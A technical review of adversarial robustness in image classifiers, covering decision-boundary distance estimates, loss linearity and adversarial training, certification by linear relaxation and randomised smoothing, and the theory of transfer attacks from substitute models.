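In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), the first-order estimate of the distance to the decision boundary was much too short except for inputs within 0.01 of the boundary. Underestimating this distance makes a network look more vulnerable than it is. Moving in the gradient's direction until the network's answer changed gave a much better approximation, though the nearest boundary point could still lie in a different direction.

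This result can be consistent with the tests of the √(d/m) law, which suggested that networks' boundaries are fairly flat near images, because a boundary can be flat even if the score is far from linear. For instance, cubing a linear classifier's score leaves the boundary and every point's distance to it unchanged. If the original score is s = w·x, the new score is s³ and its gradient is 3s²w, so the first-order estimate is a third of the true distance.

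*On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) presents two ways to estimate an input's distance to the decision boundary with little computation, along with a theory of the estimation error. For inputs close to the boundary, the theory gives a provable guarantee against attacks. For example, if the estimate is at most twice the true distance, no perturbation smaller than half the estimate can succeed.

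A short calculation shows why such guarantees hold only near the boundary. Let t be the first-order estimate for an ℓ2 attack, and let κ be the most that the gradient can change per unit of distance, divided by the gradient's length at x. A step of length D changes the score by at most ‖∇f(x)‖₂(D + κD²/2), and a step of that length along the gradient toward the boundary changes it by at least ‖∇f(x)‖₂(D − κD²/2). Setting each bound equal to |f(x)| = t‖∇f(x)‖₂ gives a lower and an upper limit on the true distance to the boundary.

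| κt | Lower limit on the true distance | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.99t | 1.01t |
| 0.1 | 0.95t | 1.06t |
| 0.5 | 0.83t | 2t |
| 10 | 0.36t | none |

When κt exceeds 0.5, the gradient may vanish before the attacker reaches the boundary, so there is no upper limit on the distance to the boundary. The lower limit still holds and is enough to certify an input as safe against any smaller perturbation. But certification requires a proven value for κ, which is difficult to obtain for a deep network and impossible for most ReLU networks because their gradients are discontinuous.

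### Why a linear loss helps and a linear score may not

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training makes networks behave more linearly. They took ResNet-18 networks trained normally on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and trained them further on adversarial examples, for 20 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. Afterwards, the loss was much less curved around test images. Goodfellow and colleagues, by contrast, had blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear.

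The network's errors under different attacks also show the change. A single gradient-sign step is the strongest ℓ∞ attack on a linear score, so more steps help only if the network is nonlinear. The table gives the measured errors on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255 of the brightness range.

| Network | Error after one attack step | Error after 20 attack steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 99.8% |
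| After adversarial fine-tuning | 39.0% | 43.1% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also bounded the smallest successful perturbation, assuming that the loss is exactly quadratic near the input. Suppose the loss has to rise by 1 to cause an error, and its gradient has length 1. With no curvature, the attacker has to move a distance of 1. The lower limit on this distance is 0.73 if the largest curvature is 1, and 0.36 if it is 10. The upper limit depends on how well the gradient lines up with the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the two was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards. With a curvature of 10, these cosines give upper limits of 0.41 and 0.37, both close to the lower limit of 0.36.

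The disagreement with Goodfellow and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because their argument is about the score and these results are about the loss. A fragile linear classifier can have a very nonlinear loss. For two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score in favour of the true class. If s is 5 and an attacker can lower it by 10, the loss rises from 0.007 to 5.0, while its first-order approximation predicts a rise to only 0.07.

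A loss that is nearly linear throughout the budget, on the other hand, has to be nearly flat wherever it is small, because it can't be negative. Let ℓ(x) be the loss at the input and γ its linearisation gap. If a perturbation δ raises the first-order approximation by a, then −δ lowers it by a. The true loss at x − δ is at least zero and at most ℓ(x) − a + γ, so a can't exceed ℓ(x) + γ. The loss at x + δ is then at most

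2ℓ(x) + 2γ.

A network classifies an input correctly whenever its loss on that input is below ln 2 (about 0.69), because the true class then has a probability above one half. If ℓ(x) and γ are both 0.1, the loss under attack is at most 0.4, so no attack can succeed.

#### Measuring the gap in the loss

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured γ for a large residual network while training it on CIFAR-10 images attacked with a budget of 8/255. They varied the number of gradient steps in the training attack and tested the resulting networks with a much stronger attack.

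| Attack steps in training | Approximate size of γ | Clean error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15.6% | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | 16.3% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 12.3% | 54.1% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 12.8% | 54.0% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 13.2% | 53.9% |

When the training attack takes only one or two steps, the network can learn a jagged loss surface on which short attacks fail but longer ones succeed. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation.

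Qin and colleagues proved that an attack can change the loss by at most its first-order effect plus γ. This is the loss version of the inequality for scores. With γ around 10, the bound can't show that any input is safe, since a loss of 0.69 may already mean an error. With γ around 0.1, it can be informative. But they estimated γ with a 50-step search, which may miss the perturbation that maximizes it, so the true γ could be larger. The measurements therefore don't prove a bound on the networks' adversarial error.

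#### Training for linearity

If near-linearity of the loss causes robustness, then training for it directly should also make networks robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this by penalizing the loss's curvature. Under a 20-step attack with a budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained this way had an error of 63.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 56.3% for adversarial training and 100% for ordinary training. Lower curvature seems to account for much of the benefit of adversarial training, though perhaps not all of it.

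Qin and colleagues instead penalised both γ and the first-order effect of the perturbation at which the linear approximation is least accurate. In one experiment they penalised only γ, using a two-step search to find that perturbation. The resulting network had an adversarial error of 55.5%, compared with 100% for a network trained with two-step adversarial training. This is consistent with the argument that a nearly linear loss is enough to limit the damage from a perturbation.

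Training a ResNet-152 on ImageNet with both penalties took 7 hours, compared with 36 hours for adversarial training. On 1,000 test images with a budget of 4/255, the network's measured adversarial error was 53.0%, compared with 60.3% for adversarial training. At 16/255, the new method was no better than the old ones, and every network had an error above 92%.

A more linear loss also brings the error measured with a weak attack closer to the error measured with a strong one. On CIFAR-10, replacing a weak attack with a very strong one raised the measured error of an adversarially trained network from 42.1% to 50.2%. For a network trained with the linearity penalties, it rose only from 43.6% to 47.2%. These results are from 2019 and no longer represent the best defences, but they show how much a measured error can depend on the attack.

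Researchers have since developed penalties that take less computation. *SORA* (2026) describes ELLE, which Rocamora and colleagues introduced in 2024. ELLE picks two random points within the budget and a third on the line between them. The penalty is the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value given by linear interpolation. This needs only three evaluations of the loss and no search for an attack. It helps prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against one-step attacks suddenly becomes vulnerable to stronger ones. The regulariser by Johnson and Rim takes as much computation as 2.8 attack steps, which is 8.7 times less than adversarial training with 40 steps on MNIST.

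Robust training often leaves fewer linear pieces near the data as well. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's comparison, ordinary networks had about three times as many pieces per unit of length as DiffAI networks. Adversarial training with projected gradient descent reduced the number by about a third on CIFAR-10 but increased it slightly on MNIST.

*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) offers a possible reason why having fewer pieces is associated with robustness. During training, a network can become nearly constant around the training inputs, with most of its switching points close to the decision boundary. The paper gives bounds relating the number of pieces to how much the network's output varies near the data, but notes that this may not fully explain what happens during training.

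### Linear relaxation

A search for the gap can't prove that it is small. Linear relaxation constructs a linear function that is provably below the score everywhere within the budget. If this function stays positive for the true class, no attack within the budget can succeed.

In the version by Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, the first step is to find a range for every hidden unit's input. Suppose the input z of a ReLU unit must lie between l and u. If l and u have the same sign, the unit can't switch and needs no relaxation. If the range includes both signs, two parallel lines enclose the output:

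kz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ kz − kl, with k = u/(u − l).

The unit's output is then kz + m for some unknown m between 0 and −kl. Replacing every unit this way makes the score a linear function of the network's input plus a weighted sum of the unknown m's. To get a lower bound, the method sets each m to whichever extreme value makes the score lower. The dual-norm formula then gives the exact minimum of the remaining linear function within the budget.

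The ranges for each layer come from the same calculation on the layers before it. With more than two classes, the method bounds the difference between the true class's score and each other class's score. An input counts toward the certified error unless all these bounds are positive.

#### An example with one ReLU

Take the score 0.5 + max(0, x₁ + 2x₂) at the input (1, 0), where the true class is +. The unit's input is 1 there, and an ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can change it by up to 3ε. Replacing the unit with its lower line gives the score 0.5 + k(x₁ + 2x₂), whose weights have an ℓ1 norm of 3k. The minimum of this score under attack is therefore 0.5 + k − 3kε.

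| Budget | Range of the unit's input | k | Proven minimum score | True minimum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 to 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 to 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −2 to 4 | 0.67 | −0.83 | 0.5 |

The relaxation is exact at a budget of 0.25 because the unit can't switch. At a budget of 0.5 it is loose but still certifies the input. At a budget of 1 it fails to certify the input, although the true score is at least 0.5 at every budget.

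Interval bound propagation does better here, giving the correct minimum of 0.5 from only the fact that a ReLU's output is at least zero. Liu and colleagues note that neither method is always tighter, so they compute both bounds for each layer and keep the better one. Intervals tend to work better in shallow or very narrow networks, and linear relaxation tends to work better in others.

#### Why the bounds get looser with depth

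Interval bounds get looser with every layer because they ignore how the units' inputs depend on each other. In a random network with 100 units per layer and weights of variance 1/100, the absolute weights into each unit add up to about 8. If every input can vary by r, the interval bound on the variation in the next unit's input is therefore about 8r. A ReLU cuts a range centred on zero in half, which leaves a factor of about 4 per layer, or 1,024 after five layers. The actual ℓ2 length of a perturbation can grow by a factor of at most about 2 per layer, or 32 after five.

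Linear relaxation loses less precision because it tracks how each unit depends on the network's input, so opposing effects can cancel. But every unit that might switch adds another unknown m, and the method assumes that all of them take their worst values at once, even if no single perturbation could cause this. The resulting ranges are too wide, so more units in the next layer appear able to switch, and each has a larger possible m. For 10 layers of 1,000 units, the formulas by Liu and colleagues also imply that linear relaxation needs roughly 10,000 times as many operations as interval propagation.

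Another way to certify an input is to bound the network's local Lipschitz constant K, the most that the score can change per unit of distance within the budget. The input is safe if yf(x) > Kε. For a linear classifier, the smallest valid K is the dual norm of the weights, so this test is exact. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) estimated K for two networks, one trained with a penalty on its gradients. That network had lower estimates and fewer inputs that failed the test at every region size. Certification therefore depends on how a network was trained as well as on the proof method.

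### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the difficulty with depth because it needs only the network's answers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the most common answer. With two classes, if a share p of all noisy copies would get this answer and p is above one half, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than

σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's answer.

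The proof relies on the fact that, among all regions that contain a share p of the copies of an input with Gaussian noise added, a half-space loses probability fastest when the input moves straight toward its boundary. The worst case for any network is therefore a linear classifier. If an input is a distance r from a linear boundary, p is Φ(r/σ) and the formula gives exactly r. Smoothing does not change any of a linear classifier's answers, so the certified radius is the true distance to the original boundary.

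In practice, p has to be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies of the input. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network gives all of 100,000 copies the same label. Then, at 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.99993, which certifies a radius of 1.9. The method can't certify a larger radius with these settings, even if the boundary is much farther away.

A radius of 1.9 is a better guarantee for small images than for large ones. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations of length up to 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image, which this radius covers. On a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same budget allows lengths up to 12.2. Certifying that radius with the same number of copies would require σ to be at least 3.2, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1. Few networks could recognise the photograph under so much noise.

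## Attacks computed on a linear substitute model

An attacker who doesn't know the target classifier's gradient can compute perturbations on a substitute model trained for the same task. If the target and the substitute are both linear, the angle between their weight vectors determines how much of the attack's effect carries over to the target.

### The cosine condition

Let w be the target's weight vector, v the substitute's, and θ the angle between them. The strongest ℓ2 attack on the substitute moves an input of class y by −yεv/‖v‖₂. This lowers the target's product y(w·x + b) by

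ε(w·v)/‖v‖₂ = ε‖w‖₂ cos θ.

The target is therefore wrong after the attack exactly when

y(w·x + b)/‖w‖₂ ≤ ε cos θ.

The left side is the target's margin, which is negative if the target already misclassifies the input. A direct attack has a cosine of 1, so a transferred attack with budget ε has the same effect as a direct attack with budget ε cos θ. If the cosine is zero or negative, the attack causes no new errors.

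In the Gaussian example with 1,000 coordinates of mean 0.1, the target's weights are w = μ. Its error under a transferred attack is Q(3.16 − ε cos θ). The table uses an ℓ2 budget of ε = 1.58.

| Cosine between the weight vectors | Equivalent direct budget | Target's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct attack) | 1.58 | 5.7% |
| 0.9 | 1.42 | 4.1% |
| 0.7 | 1.11 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.2% |
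| 0 | 0 | 0.08% |

A cosine of 0.5 is high in 1,000 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03. The averaged-sample classifier reaches 0.5 with 33 training examples.

If the target also has to learn from data, two accurate classifiers can be poorly aligned. Suppose the target and the substitute each average 100 separate examples. Each has a clean error of 1.3%, but the cosine between their weight vectors is 0.5 because the noise in their weights is unrelated. With the same budget, a direct attack raises the target's error to 26%, while a transferred attack raises it to 7%. The direct attack exploits the noise in the target's weights, and the substitute contains no information about that noise.

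Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker moves each coordinate according to the sign of the substitute's weight. The ratio Σwᵢ sign(vᵢ)/‖w‖₁ then replaces the cosine. It measures how often the signs agree, weighted by the size of the target's weights. For the substitute trained on 33 examples, 72% of the signs agree with those of μ, so this ratio is 0.44. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the attack computed on this substitute gives an error of 0.7%, compared with 5.7% for a direct attack.

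### How much accurate linear classifiers must agree

Two linear classifiers can separate the same training data and still have perpendicular weight vectors, in which case attacks don't transfer between them. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) proved that a max-margin substitute always has some alignment with the target. The max-margin classifier is the one whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest training input.

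Let γ* be that largest possible distance, and let w* be the max-margin weights, scaled to length 1. A standard result gives w* = Σαᵢyᵢxᵢ, where the αᵢ are at least zero, are positive only for the training inputs nearest the boundary, and satisfy Σαᵢyᵢ = 0. For any other separating classifier with weights w of length 1 and a smallest margin of γ,

w·w* = Σαᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ γΣαᵢ.

Applying the same calculation to w* gives 1 = γ*Σαᵢ, so the cosine between the two classifiers is at least γ/γ*. If the target's smallest margin is half the best possible, its cosine with the max-margin classifier is at least 0.5.

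The guarantee disappears as γ approaches zero. Charles and colleagues state that one fixed perturbation length is enough for every training input and every separating classifier, but this can't be right. Suppose there are + inputs at (0, 1) and (10, 1) and a − input at (0, −1), so the max-margin weights are (0, 1). A classifier with weights (1, 0.01) and no constant term also separates them, but the input (10, 1) has to move about 1,000 along the max-margin direction before the classifier changes its label. Making the second weight smaller increases this distance without limit.

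Another theorem covers two linear classifiers trained on independent samples. If each sample has 10,000 examples, each classifier labels 95% of its sample correctly with a score of at least 1 in absolute value, and scores can't exceed 10, then a single direction works against both classifiers on at least 58% of each training set. Here too, a direction works if some step along it, however long, changes the answer.

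An attack direction computed on a linear substitute may fail completely against a network. Suppose there is a − input at (0, 0) and + inputs at (1, 1) and (1, −1). The max-margin linear classifier has weights (1, 0). A ReLU network with the score max(0, x₂) + max(0, −x₂) − 0.5 also classifies all three inputs correctly, but its score does not depend on x₁, so no step along (1, 0) changes its classification. Charles and colleagues proved that a large class of two-layer ReLU networks share an adversarial direction that also works against linear classifiers, but a direction that works against linear classifiers need not work against these networks.

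### Gradient alignment

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* extended the cosine condition to nonlinear models in 2018. To first order, an ℓ2 attack computed on a substitute raises the target's loss by ε times the length of the target's loss gradient times the cosine between the two models' loss gradients. The first two factors give the first-order effect of attacking the target directly, and the cosine, called gradient alignment, is the share of that effect that transfers.

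The paper tested this on handwritten 8s and 9s with linear classifiers, kernel machines, small neural networks and random forests. Targets and substitutes were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images. Attacks computed on better-aligned substitutes caused an error closer to that of a direct attack, and the correlation was statistically significant. More strongly regularised substitutes, including linear ones, also worked better on average, even with a fifth of the training data. The paper's explanation is that their gradients depend less on the particular training sample.

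Attacks can transfer without alignment. Random forests have no useful gradients, but attacks computed on most other models worked on them. One tree separated 8s from 9s by whether a single pixel's value exceeded 0.002, so almost any change to that pixel was enough to change the tree's classification.

#### Allowing for curvature

The linearisation gap turns the first-order estimate into a bound. Let f be the target's score and g(x) its gap, and suppose the attacker takes one step along the substitute's gradient. The attack must succeed if the target's margin is at most

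ε cos θ − g(x)/‖∇f(x)‖₂,

and must fail if the margin is more than ε cos θ + g(x)/‖∇f(x)‖₂. With a gradient of length 1, a gap of 0.1 and a budget of 1, a direct attack is certain to work on margins up to 0.9. At a cosine of 0.5 the limit is 0.4, and at 0.1 the bound guarantees nothing.

A larger budget doesn't fully make up for poor alignment, because the gap also grows with the budget. If the gradient changes by at most κ times its own length per unit of distance, the gap term is at most κε²/2. The largest margin at which the attack is guaranteed to succeed is then cos²θ/(2κ), so halving the cosine cuts this margin to a quarter.

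### Bounds on transfer between two networks

*TRS* (2021) proved lower and upper bounds on how often attacks transfer between networks. These bounds guarantee low transferability between smooth models with dissimilar gradients. Without smoothness, gradients that differ at the original input may still align a short distance away.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, reworked the lower bound. They count an attack as transferring if both models are right before it and wrong after it. Their bound on the probability of this depends on:

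- how often the perturbation fools the substitute;
- the clean error of both models, since an input that either model already gets wrong can't count;
- the curvature of both models' losses;
- S, the lowest cosine between the two loss gradients at any input.

Imperfect alignment lowers the bound by √(2 − 2S) times a factor, where √(2 − 2S) is the distance between two vectors of length 1 with cosine S. The factor is about 1 under the conditions Zhang and colleagues expect in practice, if the attack nearly always fools the substitute. The bound can't exceed 100% when S is 1, so with this factor it is at most about 55% when S is 0.9, and it gives no information when S is 0.5 or less. Attacks may still transfer at these values of S, as the linear example shows.

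For the curvature term, *TRS* used a limit on how fast the gradient can change anywhere, which Zhang and colleagues replaced with the largest curvature at unmodified inputs. Curvature at the starting point limits the gap only if it doesn't increase along the attacker's path. In a ReLU network, the gradient can jump on that path even if the curvature at the start is zero.

The experiments compared average cosines and average curvature with attack success, so they test the general direction of the bound's predictions rather than its numerical values. Adversarially training the substitutes with a small budget made them much smoother and only slightly less aligned with ordinary targets, and attacks computed on them transferred better. With large budgets, the substitutes became hardly any smoother, alignment kept falling, and attacks transferred less well.

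Label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly uncertain answers, separates the two factors more clearly because it made substitutes smoother but less aligned. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the success rate against a ResNet-50 fell from 79.9% for an ordinary substitute to 47.5% for one trained with label smoothing, so smoothness alone isn't enough for attacks to transfer well.

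### Bounds for sets of substitutes

An attacker may use several substitutes at once. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a generalisation problem in which models take the place of training examples. The attacker fits one perturbed input to a sample of K substitutes and hopes that it also works on target models from a different population.

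Their theorem gives an upper bound on the attack's average failure on the target population. The bound is the sum of the average failure on the K substitutes, how much that failure can rise when the perturbed input moves slightly, a measure of the difference between the two populations, and terms for the limited sample and the choice of attack.

In the simplest version, the difference between the populations is the largest gap between their average losses on any perturbed input that works well enough on the substitutes. The theorem then establishes little more than that attacks transfer if no such input affects the two populations very differently. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can't compute this difference without access to the targets, and use it as a guide for choosing varied substitutes.

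The sampling term is also large. It grows roughly as √(d/K), where d is the number of input values and K is the number of substitutes. For CIFAR-10 images, if the allowed movement of the perturbed input numerically equals the attack budget, the term is above 7 for ten substitutes and stays above 1 until there are more than 500. The simplest version uses a loss between 0 and 1, so a limit above 1 is uninformative. Allowing more movement shrinks the sampling term but raises the second term in the sum.

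### What a defender can measure

The defender can't see the attacker's substitute and so can measure only part of what the bounds require.

| Quantity | What the defender can do |
|---|---|
| Target's clean error, margins and gradient lengths | Measure them on labelled test data |
| Alignment with a known substitute, and its clean error | Measure them for any model the defender trains or obtains |
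| Alignment with the attacker's own substitute | Guess from similar models |
| Lowest alignment or highest curvature over all inputs | Estimate from a sample, which may miss the extremes |
| Difference between the populations of substitutes and targets | Estimate only by assuming which models attackers use |

If the target is linear, the defender doesn't have to guess, because a substitute's cosine with the target is at most 1. The target's exact adversarial error under a direct attack is therefore an upper limit on the error from any transferred attack with the same budget. For a network, the certified error is also an upper limit, but the error under a direct gradient attack is not, because that attack may miss perturbations that a substitute finds.

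### Making a source network more linear

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that attacks transfer because networks resemble a shared linear classifier. If so, attacks computed on a more linear network might transfer better. Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested this with a VGG-19 that was 93.3% accurate on CIFAR-10. They removed the ReLU units from its last two blocks, attacked both the original and the modified network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, and tried the perturbations on three target networks with other architectures. The table gives the average success rate on images that the target networks had classified correctly.

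| Source network | One attack step | 100 attack steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.6% | 63.7% |
| Units removed, no further training | 29.0% | 76.4% |
| Units removed, then fine-tuned | 56.2% | 91.5% |

Removing the units made the network less accurate, and a short period of fine-tuning recovered much of the lost accuracy. Guo and colleagues describe the drop in words and plot the test loss, but don't report the modified network's accuracy. The last row is somewhat optimistic because they picked the stage of fine-tuning at which attacks transferred best. Further training reduced transfer.

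Guo and colleagues conclude that the results partly verify the linear explanation. Greater linearity helped once fine-tuning had restored the network's accuracy. Without fine-tuning, the more linear network was a worse source for one-step attacks, and removing more units didn't always help. When they froze the earlier layers during fine-tuning, transfer improved at first but ended up worse than for the original network, although the later blocks were just as linear as before. They attribute the harm to lost accuracy, which makes the source's gradients less like the targets'.

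The modified network was also far from linear, since its earlier blocks kept their ReLU units. If the source and targets were all nearly linear within the budget, more attack steps would add little, but 100 steps raised the success rate from 56.2% to 91.5%. Smoother gradients in the source, which the bounds for nonlinear models also favour, might explain the better transfer even if the targets are not close to linear.
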